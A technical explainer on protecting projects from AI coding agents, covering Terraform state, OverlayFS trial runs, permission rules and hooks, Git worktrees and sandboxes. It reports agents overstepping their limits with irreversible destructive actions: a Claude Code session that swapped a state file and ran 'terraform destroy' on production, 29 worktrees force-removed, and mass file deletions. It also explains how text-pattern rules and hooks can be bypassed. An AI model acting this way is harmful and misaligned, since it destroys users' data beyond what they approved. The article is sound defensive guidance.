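Terraform's plans are only as reliable as its state file, as Alexey Grigorev learned in February 2026. He runs DataTalks.Club, an online community whose course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes the incident in detail.

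Grigorev wanted to move a second website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), where Terraform already managed the course platform. He added the new site to the existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, he let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` on his new computer. The state file, which records the existing infrastructure, was still on his old computer, so Terraform began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some of them.

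Grigorev told the agent to find these duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the missing state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then said it would finish with `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and so should remove them. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.

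`terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the current state file, and that file now described production. By about 11 p.m. the command had deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers.

The automatic nightly snapshots of the database were also gone. Amazon's event log listed one from 2 a.m., but Grigorev couldn't open it. He paid for a higher support tier, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One database table, which stored course answers, held 1,943,200 rows.

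Press coverage tends to leave out part of the cause. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but the deletion happened only after the old state file was restored. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* calls the file outdated. The file was old, but it led to the loss because it described production accurately while everyone involved believed that the agent was deleting duplicates.

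A preview could have prevented this at two points. A saved plan to destroy the duplicates, made before the agent swapped the state file, would have failed Terraform's check. A plan made after the swap would have listed the production database among the resources to destroy. Grigorev had already stopped the first run because he recognised that its list was wrong. According to his timeline, the destructive command ran with auto-approve, so Terraform didn't wait for anyone to read the second list.

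Afterwards he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. The state file is now in Amazon's online storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. He switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Someone can still remove that protection deliberately, but not with a single careless command. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night an automated job restores one and runs a query against it.

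These changes had to go well beyond previews. Grigorev told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he knew Terraform well enough to teach it, yet he still relied on the agent's explanation instead of the list of targets.

### Trial runs in a temporary filesystem layer

For commands that have no dry run, the harness can run the command for real and redirect its changes. On Linux, OverlayFS does this by placing an empty writable layer over the existing files. The result looks like the normal disk to the command, which reads the original files through it. When the command changes a file, the system copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. When the command deletes a file, the system leaves the original alone and hides it with a marker in the writable layer.

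After the command finishes, the upper layer records every file it created, changed or deleted. The developer can review the list and apply the changes to the real disk or discard the layer. `try`, an open-source command-line tool, works this way. Because the shell expansion and scripts have already run, the list shows what the command did rather than a prediction. If a cleanup meant to remove three cache folders also removed the user's private keys, the list would show both deletions.

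The layer has to cover everything the command can reach. If Linux attaches a disk separately, as it does with the Windows drives at the Mythic Society, that disk needs its own layer, or the system must hide it from the command. Otherwise, the trial would have deleted the Windows files while protecting only the Linux ones.

A temporary layer also does not stop requests to other machines. If an agent runs `terraform apply` in one, it creates real servers. Discarding the layer would then delete a locally stored state file but leave the servers running, the situation that started the trouble at DataTalks.Club. A trial run should therefore normally have no network access, which rules out commands that need to download something.

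The time and disk space a test run needs depend mostly on what the command changes. Files it only reads need no copying, so a run that writes a few small reports uses little of either. But OverlayFS normally copies a whole file at the first change, however small, so changing one record in a 20-gigabyte database file may require copying all 20 gigabytes first.

There is another gap between checking and acting when the developer keeps the changes, because the real files may have changed while the command was running or the developer was reading. A well-designed tool compares each original with its current version before merging and reports a conflict if they differ. Installing one package can also create thousands of files, so the reviewer will need a summary that lists deletions and changes outside the project first.

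### Allow rules, deny rules and hooks

Developers would tire of reviewing every command this closely, and approval fatigue already makes simpler prompts less effective. Harnesses therefore let developers set rules for routine commands in advance. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule makes the harness request approval. In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an allow rule that matches the same command.

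Allow rules work best when they name a specific operation. A developer might allow `terraform plan` and deny `terraform apply` and `terraform destroy`, which would enforce much of Grigorev's new routine. A rule that allows every command beginning with `terraform` would avoid a few more approval prompts, but it would also let the agent destroy production.

Most of these rules match patterns against the text of the command, so they have the same weakness as reading it. At the Mythic Society, a rule against deleting `/` would not have matched, because the agent's command contained `$1` where the path should be. A rule against commands beginning with `rm` would have missed it too, since the command began with `find`. The same deletion can also happen inside a script or a build tool, or through a web request, as it did at PocketOS. A longer list of patterns catches more of the usual forms but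 also blocks more harmless commands, and a developer who keeps hitting false alarms may turn the rules off.

A pre-execution hook is a small program that the harness runs before each tool call. It receives the details of the call and can block it. Because a hook is ordinary code, it can go beyond matching text to look up the current directory, convert a relative path to a full one, check which AWS account is active, or refuse to apply a Terraform plan that nobody has approved. In the Prisma case, a hook of a few lines could have read the database address from the settings file and blocked the command if the address was for the production database.

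Several developers have published ready-made hooks. *How to Stop Claude Code from Deleting Your Files* (yurukusa, 2026) promotes a tool that blocks `rm -rf`. The page also collects damage reports from GitHub, including one in which auto mode approved deleting the folder with all of a user's SSH keys, which give access to remote machines, without showing a prompt. The page is promotional and the reports are individual complaints, but the reports are a useful source of test cases. gentic.news summarises a guide by another developer, Owen Fox, who recommends using hooks with deny rules and separate Git worktrees.

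Hooks also run before the shell expands the command. The CyberSec Guru recommends analysing the expanded version instead, which would have exposed `/*`. This is sensible for simple variables, but a hook can't fully expand every command in advance, because expansion can run other commands whose output may change before the real run. A more practical rule is for the hook to refuse or ask for approval whenever a destructive command contains a variable or wildcard it can't resolve. Developers should also test what happens when the hook crashes, because some harnesses then let the command through.

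Text rules and hooks help prevent ordinary mistakes, but restricting what the agent can access is a safer way to protect anything irreplaceable. Rootly also concluded from its interview with Grigorev that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. An agent with read-only AWS credentials can still prepare a Terraform plan for review, but AWS will reject its deletion requests however the agent words the command.

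## How Git worktrees give each agent its own files

Many developers run several coding agents on one project at the same time. If the agents share a folder, they can overwrite each other's work even when every command they run is correct. Suppose one agent is changing a web shop's login page and another its search page, and both need a new setting in `config.ts`. Both read the file. The login agent adds its setting and saves. The search agent then adds its own setting to the copy it read earlier and saves the whole file, which erases the login setting. Neither agent gets an error, and Git can't restore the lost line because nobody had committed it.

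Some harnesses refuse an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it, but that check normally doesn't cover edits made by scripts and shell commands. Agents sharing a folder can also interfere with each other even when no edits are lost. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) mentions tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's own feature. An agent that sees such a failure may try to fix it by rewriting the other agent's half-finished code. At the end, the developer has a single diff that mixes two tasks.

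Git worktrees give each agent a folder with its own copy of the files, and all the folders belong to the same repository.

### Shared history, separate files

The command `git worktree add` attaches a new working tree to an existing repository. According to Git's documentation, the new worktree shares everything with the repository except a few files of its own, such as `HEAD` and `index`.

The largest shared part is the object database, which holds the committed history. The worktrees also share the list of branches, so the other agents can use one agent's commits immediately, without a push or a download. `HEAD` records which branch or commit a worktree is on, and the index holds the changes that will go into its next commit. Git keeps both in a separate directory for each worktree, inside the main repository's `.git` folder. Instead of its own `.git` folder, the worktree has a one-line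 text file, also named `.git`, that points to that directory. Because each worktree has its own index, one agent can't accidentally commit another's changes, and the agents no longer compete for the lock that Git places on an index while updating it.

Each worktree normally has its own branch. By default, Git won't check out a branch that another worktree is already using. OpenAI's *Worktrees*, part of the documentation for its Codex app, explains that commits could be lost if they were made to the same branch from two worktrees. A worktree can also have a commit checked out without a branch, which Git calls a detached HEAD.

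Since all worktrees use one `.git` folder, they don't protect the repository itself against a faulty or hostile command.

### Two agents, from creation to merge

For the web shop, the developer creates two worktrees next to the main folder, each on a new branch that starts from `main`:

```sh
cd shop
git worktree add -b agent/login ../shop-login main
git worktree add -b agent/search ../shop-search main
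git worktree list
```

The last command prints one line for each worktree, with its folder, current commit and branch:

```
/home/ana/shop         4f1c2ab [main]
/home/ana/shop-login   4f1c2ab [agent/login]
/home/ana/shop-search  4f1c2ab [agent/search]
```

The developer then starts one agent in `shop-login` and the other in `shop-search`. A lock keeps Git from removing a worktree during a cleanup while its agent is still busy:

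```sh
git worktree lock --reason "agent running" ../shop-login
```

Git added locks for worktrees on removable disks because these worktrees look deleted when someone unplugs the disk. A lock doesn't stop anyone from editing or deleting the files.

When both agents have committed their work, the developer returns to the main folder, reads each branch as a diff and merges it:

```sh
git diff main...agent/login     # what the login agent changed
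git merge agent/login
git diff main...agent/search    # what the search agent changed
git merge agent/search
```

Both agents have again added a setting to `config.ts`. If they put their settings in the same place, the second merge stops and Git marks the two versions in the file. The developer keeps both lines and completes the merge. In the shared folder, the same overlap removed the login setting without warning.

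Afterwards the developer removes the worktree and the branch:

```sh
git worktree unlock ../shop-login
git worktree remove ../shop-login
git branch -d agent/login
```

`git worktree remove` does not delete a worktree with uncommitted changes or untracked files unless the developer adds `--force`. It leaves the branch in place, and `git branch -d` deletes that branch only if its commits have been merged. If someone deletes a worktree's folder by hand, Git keeps a record of the worktree until someone runs `git worktree prune` or Git eventually clears the record automatically.

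### Disk space

A developer could also give each agent a full clone, a separate copy of the repository with its own history. That takes more space. For a project with 2 GB of history and 300 MB of current files, four agents would need:

| Arrangement | History | Files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four full clones | 4 × 2 GB | 4 × 0.3 GB | 9.2 GB |
| One repository with four worktrees | 1 × 2 GB | 4 × 0.3 GB | 3.2 GB |

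The second row counts the repository's original working tree as one of the four. The difference can be much smaller in practice, because when Git clones a repository from another folder on the same disk, it normally links to the existing history files instead of copying them. Installed dependencies add the same amount to both rows. If each copy needs 1 GB of packages, the totals become 13.2 GB and 7.2 GB.

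### Worktrees in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Hermes

Several harnesses now run these commands for the developer. Starting Claude Code with the `--worktree` option and a name creates a worktree inside the project's `.claude/worktrees` folder, on a new branch, and opens the session there. According to an edition of Anthropic's documentation that mentions version 2.1.277, the worktree starts by default from the default branch on the server, usually `main`. This gives the agent a clean start but leaves out commits the developer hasn't pushed, so an agent asked to continue a half-finished feature may not find the earlier work. Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"` starts the worktree from the developer's current local commit instead.

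A Claude Code session can also hand parts of a task to subagents, each with its own context. Adding `isolation: worktree` to a subagent's definition gives it a temporary worktree each time it runs. Claude Code deletes the worktree afterwards if the subagent changed nothing.

Claude Code enforces part of this separation. In a worktree session, it blocks its own editing tools from changing files in the main checkout, the developer's original working tree. It also blocks shell commands that point Git at that checkout. But these checks don't track which files a command writes, so a `cp` command can still overwrite a file in the main checkout if the session's other permissions allow it.

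As of June 2026, OpenAI's Codex app creates worktrees with a detached HEAD, so it can start several from the same branch without creating a new branch for each. If the developer chooses a branch with uncommitted changes, Codex copies those into the worktree too. The Handoff function moves a conversation and its code between the worktree and the developer's own checkout. OpenAI recommends Handoff for projects where only one copy of the application can run at a time.

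In Cursor, the developer can start an agent in a worktree from the Agents Window or with the `/worktree` command. Cursor's *Worktrees*, which covers version 3.5 and later, also describes the `/best-of-n` command. It gives one task to several models, each in its own worktree. The developer then compares the results and picks one, and Cursor does not merge any of them automatically.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can start a new session in a worktree with the `-w` option or move a running session into one with `/worktree new`. According to Nous Research's *Git Worktrees*, Hermes also keeps a separate checkpoint history for each worktree, so undoing one agent's edits doesn't affect another's.

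All four products delete some worktrees automatically to save space. By default, Codex keeps its 15 most recent worktrees and Cursor keeps 25 per machine. Their cleanup rules differ in what unfinished work they preserve.

### Setting up a fresh checkout

A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks. It lacks installed packages, compiled code and the local settings file, often named `.env`. An agent that starts before anyone has set these up will see tests fail and may spend its first half hour changing code that was already correct.

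The setup is usually a short script. Cursor runs one automatically if the project has a `.cursor/worktrees.json` file. Cursor's example for a JavaScript project installs the packages and copies `.env` from the main checkout. Codex can also run a setup script. Claude Code copies the ignored files listed in `.worktreeinclude`, but the developer or the agent still has to install the packages. Copying `.env` puts its passwords in every folder where an agent works.

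Installing packages separately in every worktree takes time, but Cursor advises against linking to the main checkout's package folder instead, because this can cause problems in the main checkout. An agent that upgrades a package through the link would upgrade it for every checkout that shares the folder. Nous Research does share one installation among worktrees when developing Hermes's own interface, but it uses special helper programs to do so. For most projects, a package manager with a shared download cache is simpler and saves much of the time.

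Large files can also be missing. Some projects use Git LFS, an extension that stores large files outside the repository and leaves small placeholders in it. Hermes turns off the repository's filters when it creates a worktree, so the worktree has placeholders instead of the large files until someone runs `git lfs pull`.

### Ports, test databases and caches

Worktrees give each agent its own files, but they don't isolate the programs the agents run. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* notes that parallel agents still share ports, databases and external services, a problem "that teams discover quickly".

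A port is the number at which a program accepts network connections. If both agents start the web shop on port 3000, the second server usually fails to start or picks another port. If the second agent doesn't notice, it may test the first agent's version on port 3000, and its tests may pass even though its own code is broken.

Sharing a test database causes less predictable problems. Many test suites empty the tables before each test, so two suites running on the same database delete each other's data and fail at random. Changes to the database's structure are worse because they persist. One of Cursor's example setups copies `.env` and then runs the project's database migrations, the scripts that change that structure. If the copied file contains the address of a shared database, every new worktree will run its migrations there, including those that exist only on an unfinished branch.

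Build tools may also keep a cache outside the project folder. Two branches can share it safely if it identifies each entry by the content it was built from. If it uses only file names, an agent may get code compiled from the other branch.

The usual solution is to give every worktree its own values:

```sh
# shop-login/.env
PORT=3101
DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhost/shop_login
CACHE_DIR=.cache

# shop-search/.env
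PORT=3102
DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhost/shop_search
CACHE_DIR=.cache
```

The two cache folders are separate because `.cache` is a path relative to each worktree. These settings only work if the application reads them, and older projects often have a port number written directly into the code. A test account with a payment company is also harder to duplicate than a local database, so tests that share an account may have to run one at a time.

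### What Git can and can't detect when merging

Worktrees postpone conflicts between agents until someone merges their branches. Git then compares each branch with the latest commit they have in common. If only one branch changed a passage, Git takes that change. If both changed it in different ways, Git reports a conflict. It also reports one if one agent edited a file that the other deleted, or if both created a file with the same name but different contents.

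Git compares text and doesn't check whether the merged program works. The login agent might make `getUser()` require a second argument while the search agent adds a call to it with one argument in another file. Both branches could pass their own tests and merge without a conflict, but the merged program would be broken. So the tests have to run again on the merged code.

Two agents may also do the same job. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) examined 6,945 pairs of agents' pull requests with nearly identical titles. In 79.6% of the pairs, the two requests changed no files in common, so a check for overlapping files would have missed the possible duplicate.

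### How often agents' branches conflict

The largest count of merge conflicts is in *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), which simulated merging GitHub pull requests by five coding agents into their target branches. Of 107,026 simulated merges, 27.67% produced a conflict. A pull request with conflicts typically had them in two files.

That rate probably overstates the risk for a branch that someone merges promptly. The data contains only unmerged requests, because Git doesn't preserve conflicts that people resolve before a merge. Some may have stayed open because of a conflict, and others may have developed conflicts after their authors abandoned them. There is also no comparable figure for human work. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an older study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that study sampled completed merges.

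Larger requests generally conflicted more often. The conflict rate was 9.9% for requests that changed about 2 lines and nearly 30% for those that changed about 25. It levelled off at 32% to 33% beyond about 50 lines and fell slightly for the largest requests. Keeping an agent's task small therefore helps most when the change is well under 50 lines. The rates also differed by product, from about 15% for Copilot to about 32% for Codex, but developers may use the products for different work.

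Worktree users are more concerned with conflicts between two agents than with conflicts between an agent and the main branch. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) measured conflicts between agents by merging pairs of agents' pull requests that had been open at the same time, one pair from each repository. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the 601 pairs by the same product and 41.7% of the 115 pairs by different products. Most of the conflicting files were source code, and about 42% of the conflicts involved a file that one agent had deleted or that both had created. The data ends in July 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

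Subramanian and colleagues have since withdrawn their interpretation of the second figure as a sign that agents from different companies work badly together. In 60 repositories that had both kinds of pair, same-product pairs conflicted in 17 and mixed pairs in 26, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the original gap probably came from differences between the repositories.

Their follow-up also found that 79 of the 167 conflicts were between pull requests that hadn't changed any of the same files. This can happen when the branches start from different versions of `main`. Say the login branch started from Monday's version and the search branch from Thursday's. Their latest common commit is Monday's, so the search branch also brings in everything colleagues added to `main` in between. The login agent's edits can conflict with those additions even if the search agent never touched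 the file. When Subramanian and colleagues rebuilt 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, all 48 merged cleanly. They couldn't rebuild the other 31.

Developers who divide work by file should therefore also start the worktrees from the same commit, or bring each branch up to date before merging. They can also test a merge at any time without changing any files:

```sh
git merge-tree --write-tree agent/login agent/search
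```

The command lists any conflicting files. In the study, such a check took a median of 0.02 seconds, so there is little reason to predict which branches will conflict instead of checking every pair.

Another way to avoid conflicts is to delay tasks that are likely to overlap. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this with the history of 97 repositories. Running all tasks one after another removed every overlap in changed files, but the median project took 167.3% longer. Delaying only the tasks that a model predicted would overlap removed a median of 91.7% of overlaps and added 65.0% to the time. The simulation counted shared files as overlaps, though many of them would have merged without trouble.

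### Experiments with parallel agents on one codebase

The most direct test of worktrees is in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026). A manager agent divided a large task among "engineer" agents, which either had their own worktrees or shared one folder with instructions to stay out of each other's files. All the agents in this comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

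| Benchmark | One agent | Shared folder | Separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Agents sharing a folder did worse than a single agent on PaperBench, where the manager had to work out the structure of the code itself. On Commit0-Lite, the files and their dependencies were known in advance, and instructions alone helped. The three-point differences are small enough that they might not appear again in another set of runs. The six-point gain over a single agent on PaperBench is more convincing, and the other two models tested also did better with the full system than as single agents.

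With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worktree system cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite. It also took 1,583 seconds on Commit0-Lite, compared with 693 for the single agent, partly because the manager had to merge and test the results one at a time. Results on Commit0-Lite improved when the number of engineer agents rose from two to four, but got worse with eight.

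*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a much larger speed-up, with four agents in worktrees finishing 3.2 to 3.9 times faster than one. Those agents were exploring separate solutions, so they had little to coordinate. The study also estimated the single agent's time by adding up the times of the four, instead of measuring it in a separate run. If the agents slowed each other down, that method overstates the speed-up.

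Agents do much worse when their tasks overlap. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each, chosen so that both would probably need to change related code. The agents worked in isolated containers and could message each other. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the merged code passed both features' tests in only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent that built both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Newer models may coordinate better, but these results illustrate that separate copies don't ensure that agents' changes work together.

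Messages between the agents significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but didn't raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but still failed because they never discussed the values their code should use. Planning early helped agents avoid conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs.

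Separate copies also don't help if every agent has the same problem to solve. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler together, each in its own clone. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the common repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's rules forced the second to choose another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel. Each agent's version of the new compiler built a different random selection of files, so the agents found different bugs.

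Users of parallel agents seem to have reached a similar conclusion from experience. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants said they divided work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One participant used worktrees to protect other people's branches, and another worked on one branch at a time because using several got confusing too quickly.

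## What worktrees leave shared, and what a sandbox adds

A worktree gives an agent a folder to work in, but the operating system doesn't keep the agent there. A process that starts in `shop-login` can still change or delete any file the developer can, including those in `shop` and `shop-search`. The separation holds only while every command uses paths inside the agent's folder. This is usually enough for ordinary edits, but it fails when a script contains a path outside that folder or when an agent deletes too much while cleaning up. It gives no protection against an agent that follows hostile instructions.

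A sandbox limits what a process may read, write and connect to, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. They apply to every command run inside the sandbox, however the agent or a script words it.

### Configuration, hooks, stash and permissions

The shared `.git` folder holds history and branches, along with settings and hook scripts that affect every checkout. Chaplinsky (2026) demonstrates the effects with small test repositories in *Git worktrees are not an isolation boundary for coding agents*. If an agent sets an author email in its worktree, Git normally writes it to the shared configuration, so the developer's own commits carry it too. A hook that an agent adds can also run at the developer's next commit, with the developer's full access.

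The worktrees also share one stash, where Git keeps uncommitted changes that someone has set aside. If one agent stashes its work and another restores the latest entry, the first agent's edits end up in the second agent's folder. Git can keep a separate configuration for each worktree, but this is off by default. Even when it is on, a plain `git config` command still writes to the shared file.

Chaplinsky, writing on the blog of the software product Fletch, prefers a separate clone for each agent and reports benchmarks in which a clone used no more resources than a worktree. A clone has its own configuration, hooks and stash, but it is still only a folder, so an agent working in it can reach the rest of the disk.

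An agent can also damage the records that connect a worktree to its repository. A report on Cursor's forum, *Agent modifies git internal files outside workspace, corrupting worktree references*, describes an agent that rewrote one of these records in the main `.git` folder. The agent's edits went into a worktree that Cursor managed rather than into the project folder, and the user lost time working out which files the computer was compiling and running.

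Some products also share permissions between worktrees. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user in a worktree chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, the harness normally saves that permission in the main checkout. The permission then applies in every other worktree of the repository and remains after the original worktree is gone. A permission granted for a throwaway experiment may therefore still apply months later, when another agent is doing more delicate work. On Windows, the permission applies only in the worktree where the user granted it.

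### A build script that wrote to the main checkout

*How Claude Code Completely Broke My Git Worktree* (Takahashi, 2026) describes a session that changed files outside the worktree it started in. In the paper's simplified version of the incident, an agent in a worktree builds a small website, and the project's build script writes the finished page to a path in the main checkout, overwriting a handwritten homepage.

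One line in the web shop's build script could do the same:

```sh
cp dist/index.html ../shop/public/index.html
```

In the main folder, `../shop` points to the same project, so the line works as intended. In `shop-login`, the same line overwrites the developer's copy. The agent has only run the project's normal build command. The damage doesn't appear in its diff because Git compares only the files in that worktree.

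Takahashi's article promotes h5i, the author's own tool for sandboxed worktrees, and gives few details of the real incident. But the mechanism is easy to reproduce, and many older build scripts assume a fixed folder name.

It is less clear how often agents interfere with each other in this way. PHP Boy Scout's *They share a disk* (2026) is a developer's account of running up to a dozen agent sessions on one machine. After finding an unexplained diff, the developer wrote a simple monitor that flagged any clean repository that later had uncommitted changes. It flagged five repositories in about a week, and in every case a session was doing its assigned work. The only unexplained changes came from the developer, who had been tidying folders by hand.

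This evidence covers one person's week, and most sessions had their own project. The monitor also couldn't detect a second agent's edits in a repository that had already changed, or any damage outside the repositories. Still, the evidence suggests that accidental interference is fairly rare when agents start in different projects. Afterwards, the developer kept one rule, that an agent must use a worktree in any repository other than the one where it started.

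### Claude Code's four checks

Claude Code tries to catch some of these mistakes itself. Its blocks on editing the main checkout and on pointing Git at it are two of the four checks for worktree sessions in Anthropic's documentation, in an edition that mentions version 2.1.302. The Git check covers options, environment variables and changes of folder. The other two checks concern where a command runs and how it is written:

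- Working directory: the harness blocks a shell command that would run in the main checkout, or whose working directory it can't verify.
- Command shape: it blocks a command if it can't tell from the text that any Git operation will stay inside the worktree. This can happen when the command works out the name of a program only as it runs.

When Claude Code refuses a command, the model receives an error with instructions on how to proceed, such as splitting a complicated command into several simple ones. Users can't turn off the check on command shape. Claude Code applies the same checks to subagents, but for PowerShell commands it applies only the working-directory check.

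None of the four checks tracks which files a shell command writes, so they wouldn't stop the build script in Takahashi's example, which the agent runs from inside its worktree and which doesn't use Git. They are better at catching an agent that has lost track of which folder it is in. That mistake is fairly common, and running `git reset --hard` in the wrong checkout discards the developer's uncommitted edits. For the same reason, Claude Code won't adopt a folder as a worktree if its Git data leads back to the main checkout.

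A resumed session can also lose its worktree. If Claude Code can't return an interactive session to its worktree, it displays a message and continues outside the worktree. An unattended session normally stops with an error instead. But in some cases Claude Code also clears the session's link to the worktree, so the next attempt to resume continues in the current folder without isolation. Checking the folder before giving a resumed agent more work can catch this.

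### Repository settings that run commands

Creating a worktree can run code before the agent does anything. A repository can define filter drivers, which Git's documentation describes as commands that convert a file's contents when Git checks it out or stores it. Git LFS uses one to replace its placeholders with the real large files.

A repository's own configuration can define such a command, and an agent with write access to `.git` can change that configuration. If an agent followed hostile text and added a command there, Claude Code could later have run it while setting up a worktree for another agent. Since version 2.1.247, Claude Code has skipped the filter drivers in the repository's own configuration, and it doesn't create the worktree if it can't work out which ones exist. As a result, developers who set up Git LFS only for that repository get placeholders until they download the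 files themselves. Filters in a developer's global Git settings still run.

Symbolic links, which redirect any program that opens them to another location, cause similar trouble. Before version 2.1.212, a link committed to the repository could make Claude Code create a worktree's files outside the project. Claude Code now refuses to create a worktree on such a path. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, records another flaw involving links and worktrees, which a malicious repository could have used to run code outside the macOS sandbox. Version 2.1.163 fixed that flaw.

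### Mergify's 29 worktrees

Worktrees that agents leave behind can take up many gigabytes, so somebody eventually cleans them up. *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes how this went wrong at Mergify, which makes tools for handling pull requests. Gaubert had accumulated about 30 worktrees over a few weeks, several of them with unfinished, uncommitted work.

One worktree was stale because its folder no longer existed, so Gaubert asked Claude Code to remove it, which it did with `git worktree remove --force`. It then offered to clean up the worktrees Gaubert no longer needed. Gaubert replied "Yeah go ahead", expecting it to work out which ones were stale and perhaps show a list. Instead, the agent wrote a loop that ran the same command on every worktree, removing 29 within thirty seconds. The branches and their last commits survived, but all uncommitted work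 in those worktrees was lost.

Gaubert had approved the command without reading it, after weeks of reliable work by the agent. Without `--force`, Git would not have removed the worktrees with unfinished work. The agent had a reason to use the option on a worktree whose folder was missing, but then kept using it on the others. Locks would also have stopped the loop, because a single `--force` doesn't remove a locked worktree. A sandbox probably wouldn't have stopped it, because Claude Code keeps its worktrees inside the project folder, where a session that starts in the main checkout can normally write.

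Git's refusal to remove an unclean worktree without `--force` does not protect ignored files. *Agent Git worktrees eat your disk; residue-cli clears safe ones*, which announces a cleanup tool, reports a test with Git 2.50.1 on a worktree that was clean except for an ignored `.env` file. Git removed the worktree without `--force` and deleted the file. It would also delete a local database or notes if the project's ignore patterns covered them.

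The tool keeps a worktree if it contains ignored files that nobody can regenerate, or commits that no branch, tag or remote copy includes. The second case matters for the Codex app, which starts its worktrees without a branch. The tool also checks for running processes, but their absence doesn't prove that the work is finished, because a developer may have closed a session overnight and plan to resume it.

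Automatic cleanup has the same problem. When an interactive session ends, Claude Code removes the worktree without asking only if the session has no name and Claude Code finds no changed files, untracked files or new commits. Ignored files aren't on Anthropic's list, so developers shouldn't keep the only copy of anything in them. In a Cursor forum thread, *Cursor deletes active git worktree regulary*, users report losing worktrees with uncommitted changes, in one case twice, and say they suspect the cleanup feature.

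The easiest protection is to have the agent commit often, even when its work is half finished, because commits on a branch remain after the worktree is removed.

### The report of 48,218 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online and the press accounts are based on it, so the developer is the only source for the details. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* used "allegedly" in its headline.

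According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent for eleven repairs to software that analyses old stock-option data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved replacing an old test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that redirect to other folders. These junctions led to the live files.

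The agent wrote a Python script to delete the old mirror. According to Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links but did not treat junctions as links, so it went through them and deleted what it found. Of the 55,550 files that disappeared, only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The script also deleted most of the local Git repository, including the stored file contents. Git's index still listed 7,221 paths, but those files could not be restored from the repository.

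Neither TechRadar nor Volný mentions a Git worktree. The mirror appears to have been an ordinary copy of a folder, so the case is poor evidence about worktrees. The same accident could happen in a worktree if a developer has linked its package folder to the main checkout to save space. When Claude Code removes a worktree on Windows, it deletes such a link without deleting the files it points to, but this safeguard doesn't cover a cleanup script the agent has written itself.

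Deletions can also spread without any links. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder, after which it deleted about 700 GB from the C: drive. The user had given Codex full access to the computer and accepts part of the blame for doing so.

### How a sandbox enforces file limits

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (May 2026 edition) explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox for shell commands uses Seatbelt, part of macOS, or a program called bubblewrap on Linux and in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2. The harness starts each command inside the sandbox with a list of places where the command may write. When the command tries to change a file, the kernel, the central part of the operating system, allows or refuses the change based on the file's actual location. Any program the command starts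 inherits the same limits.

If a sandboxed agent in `shop-login` ran the build script from the earlier example, the `cp` line would fail. The kernel would block the write without parsing the script or expanding its variables. In the same sandbox, the December 2025 command with the stray `~/` could have deleted only files inside the project folder. Links don't bypass the limit, because the kernel checks where the path finally leads.

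By default, a sandboxed command can write to the current folder and its subfolders, and can read nearly the whole disk. Developers can add other writable folders for tools that need them. Committing from a worktree also requires write access to the shared `.git` folder. Claude Code grants that access if the session starts at the worktree's root, so a sandboxed agent can still mistakenly change the history and branches that all worktrees share.

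Setting up the sandbox takes little work. A Mac needs no extra software, Linux needs two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a change to a system security setting. Anthropic describes the slowdown as minimal. The bigger problem is dealing with programs that don't run properly inside the sandbox, such as Docker.

### Why file and network limits depend on each other

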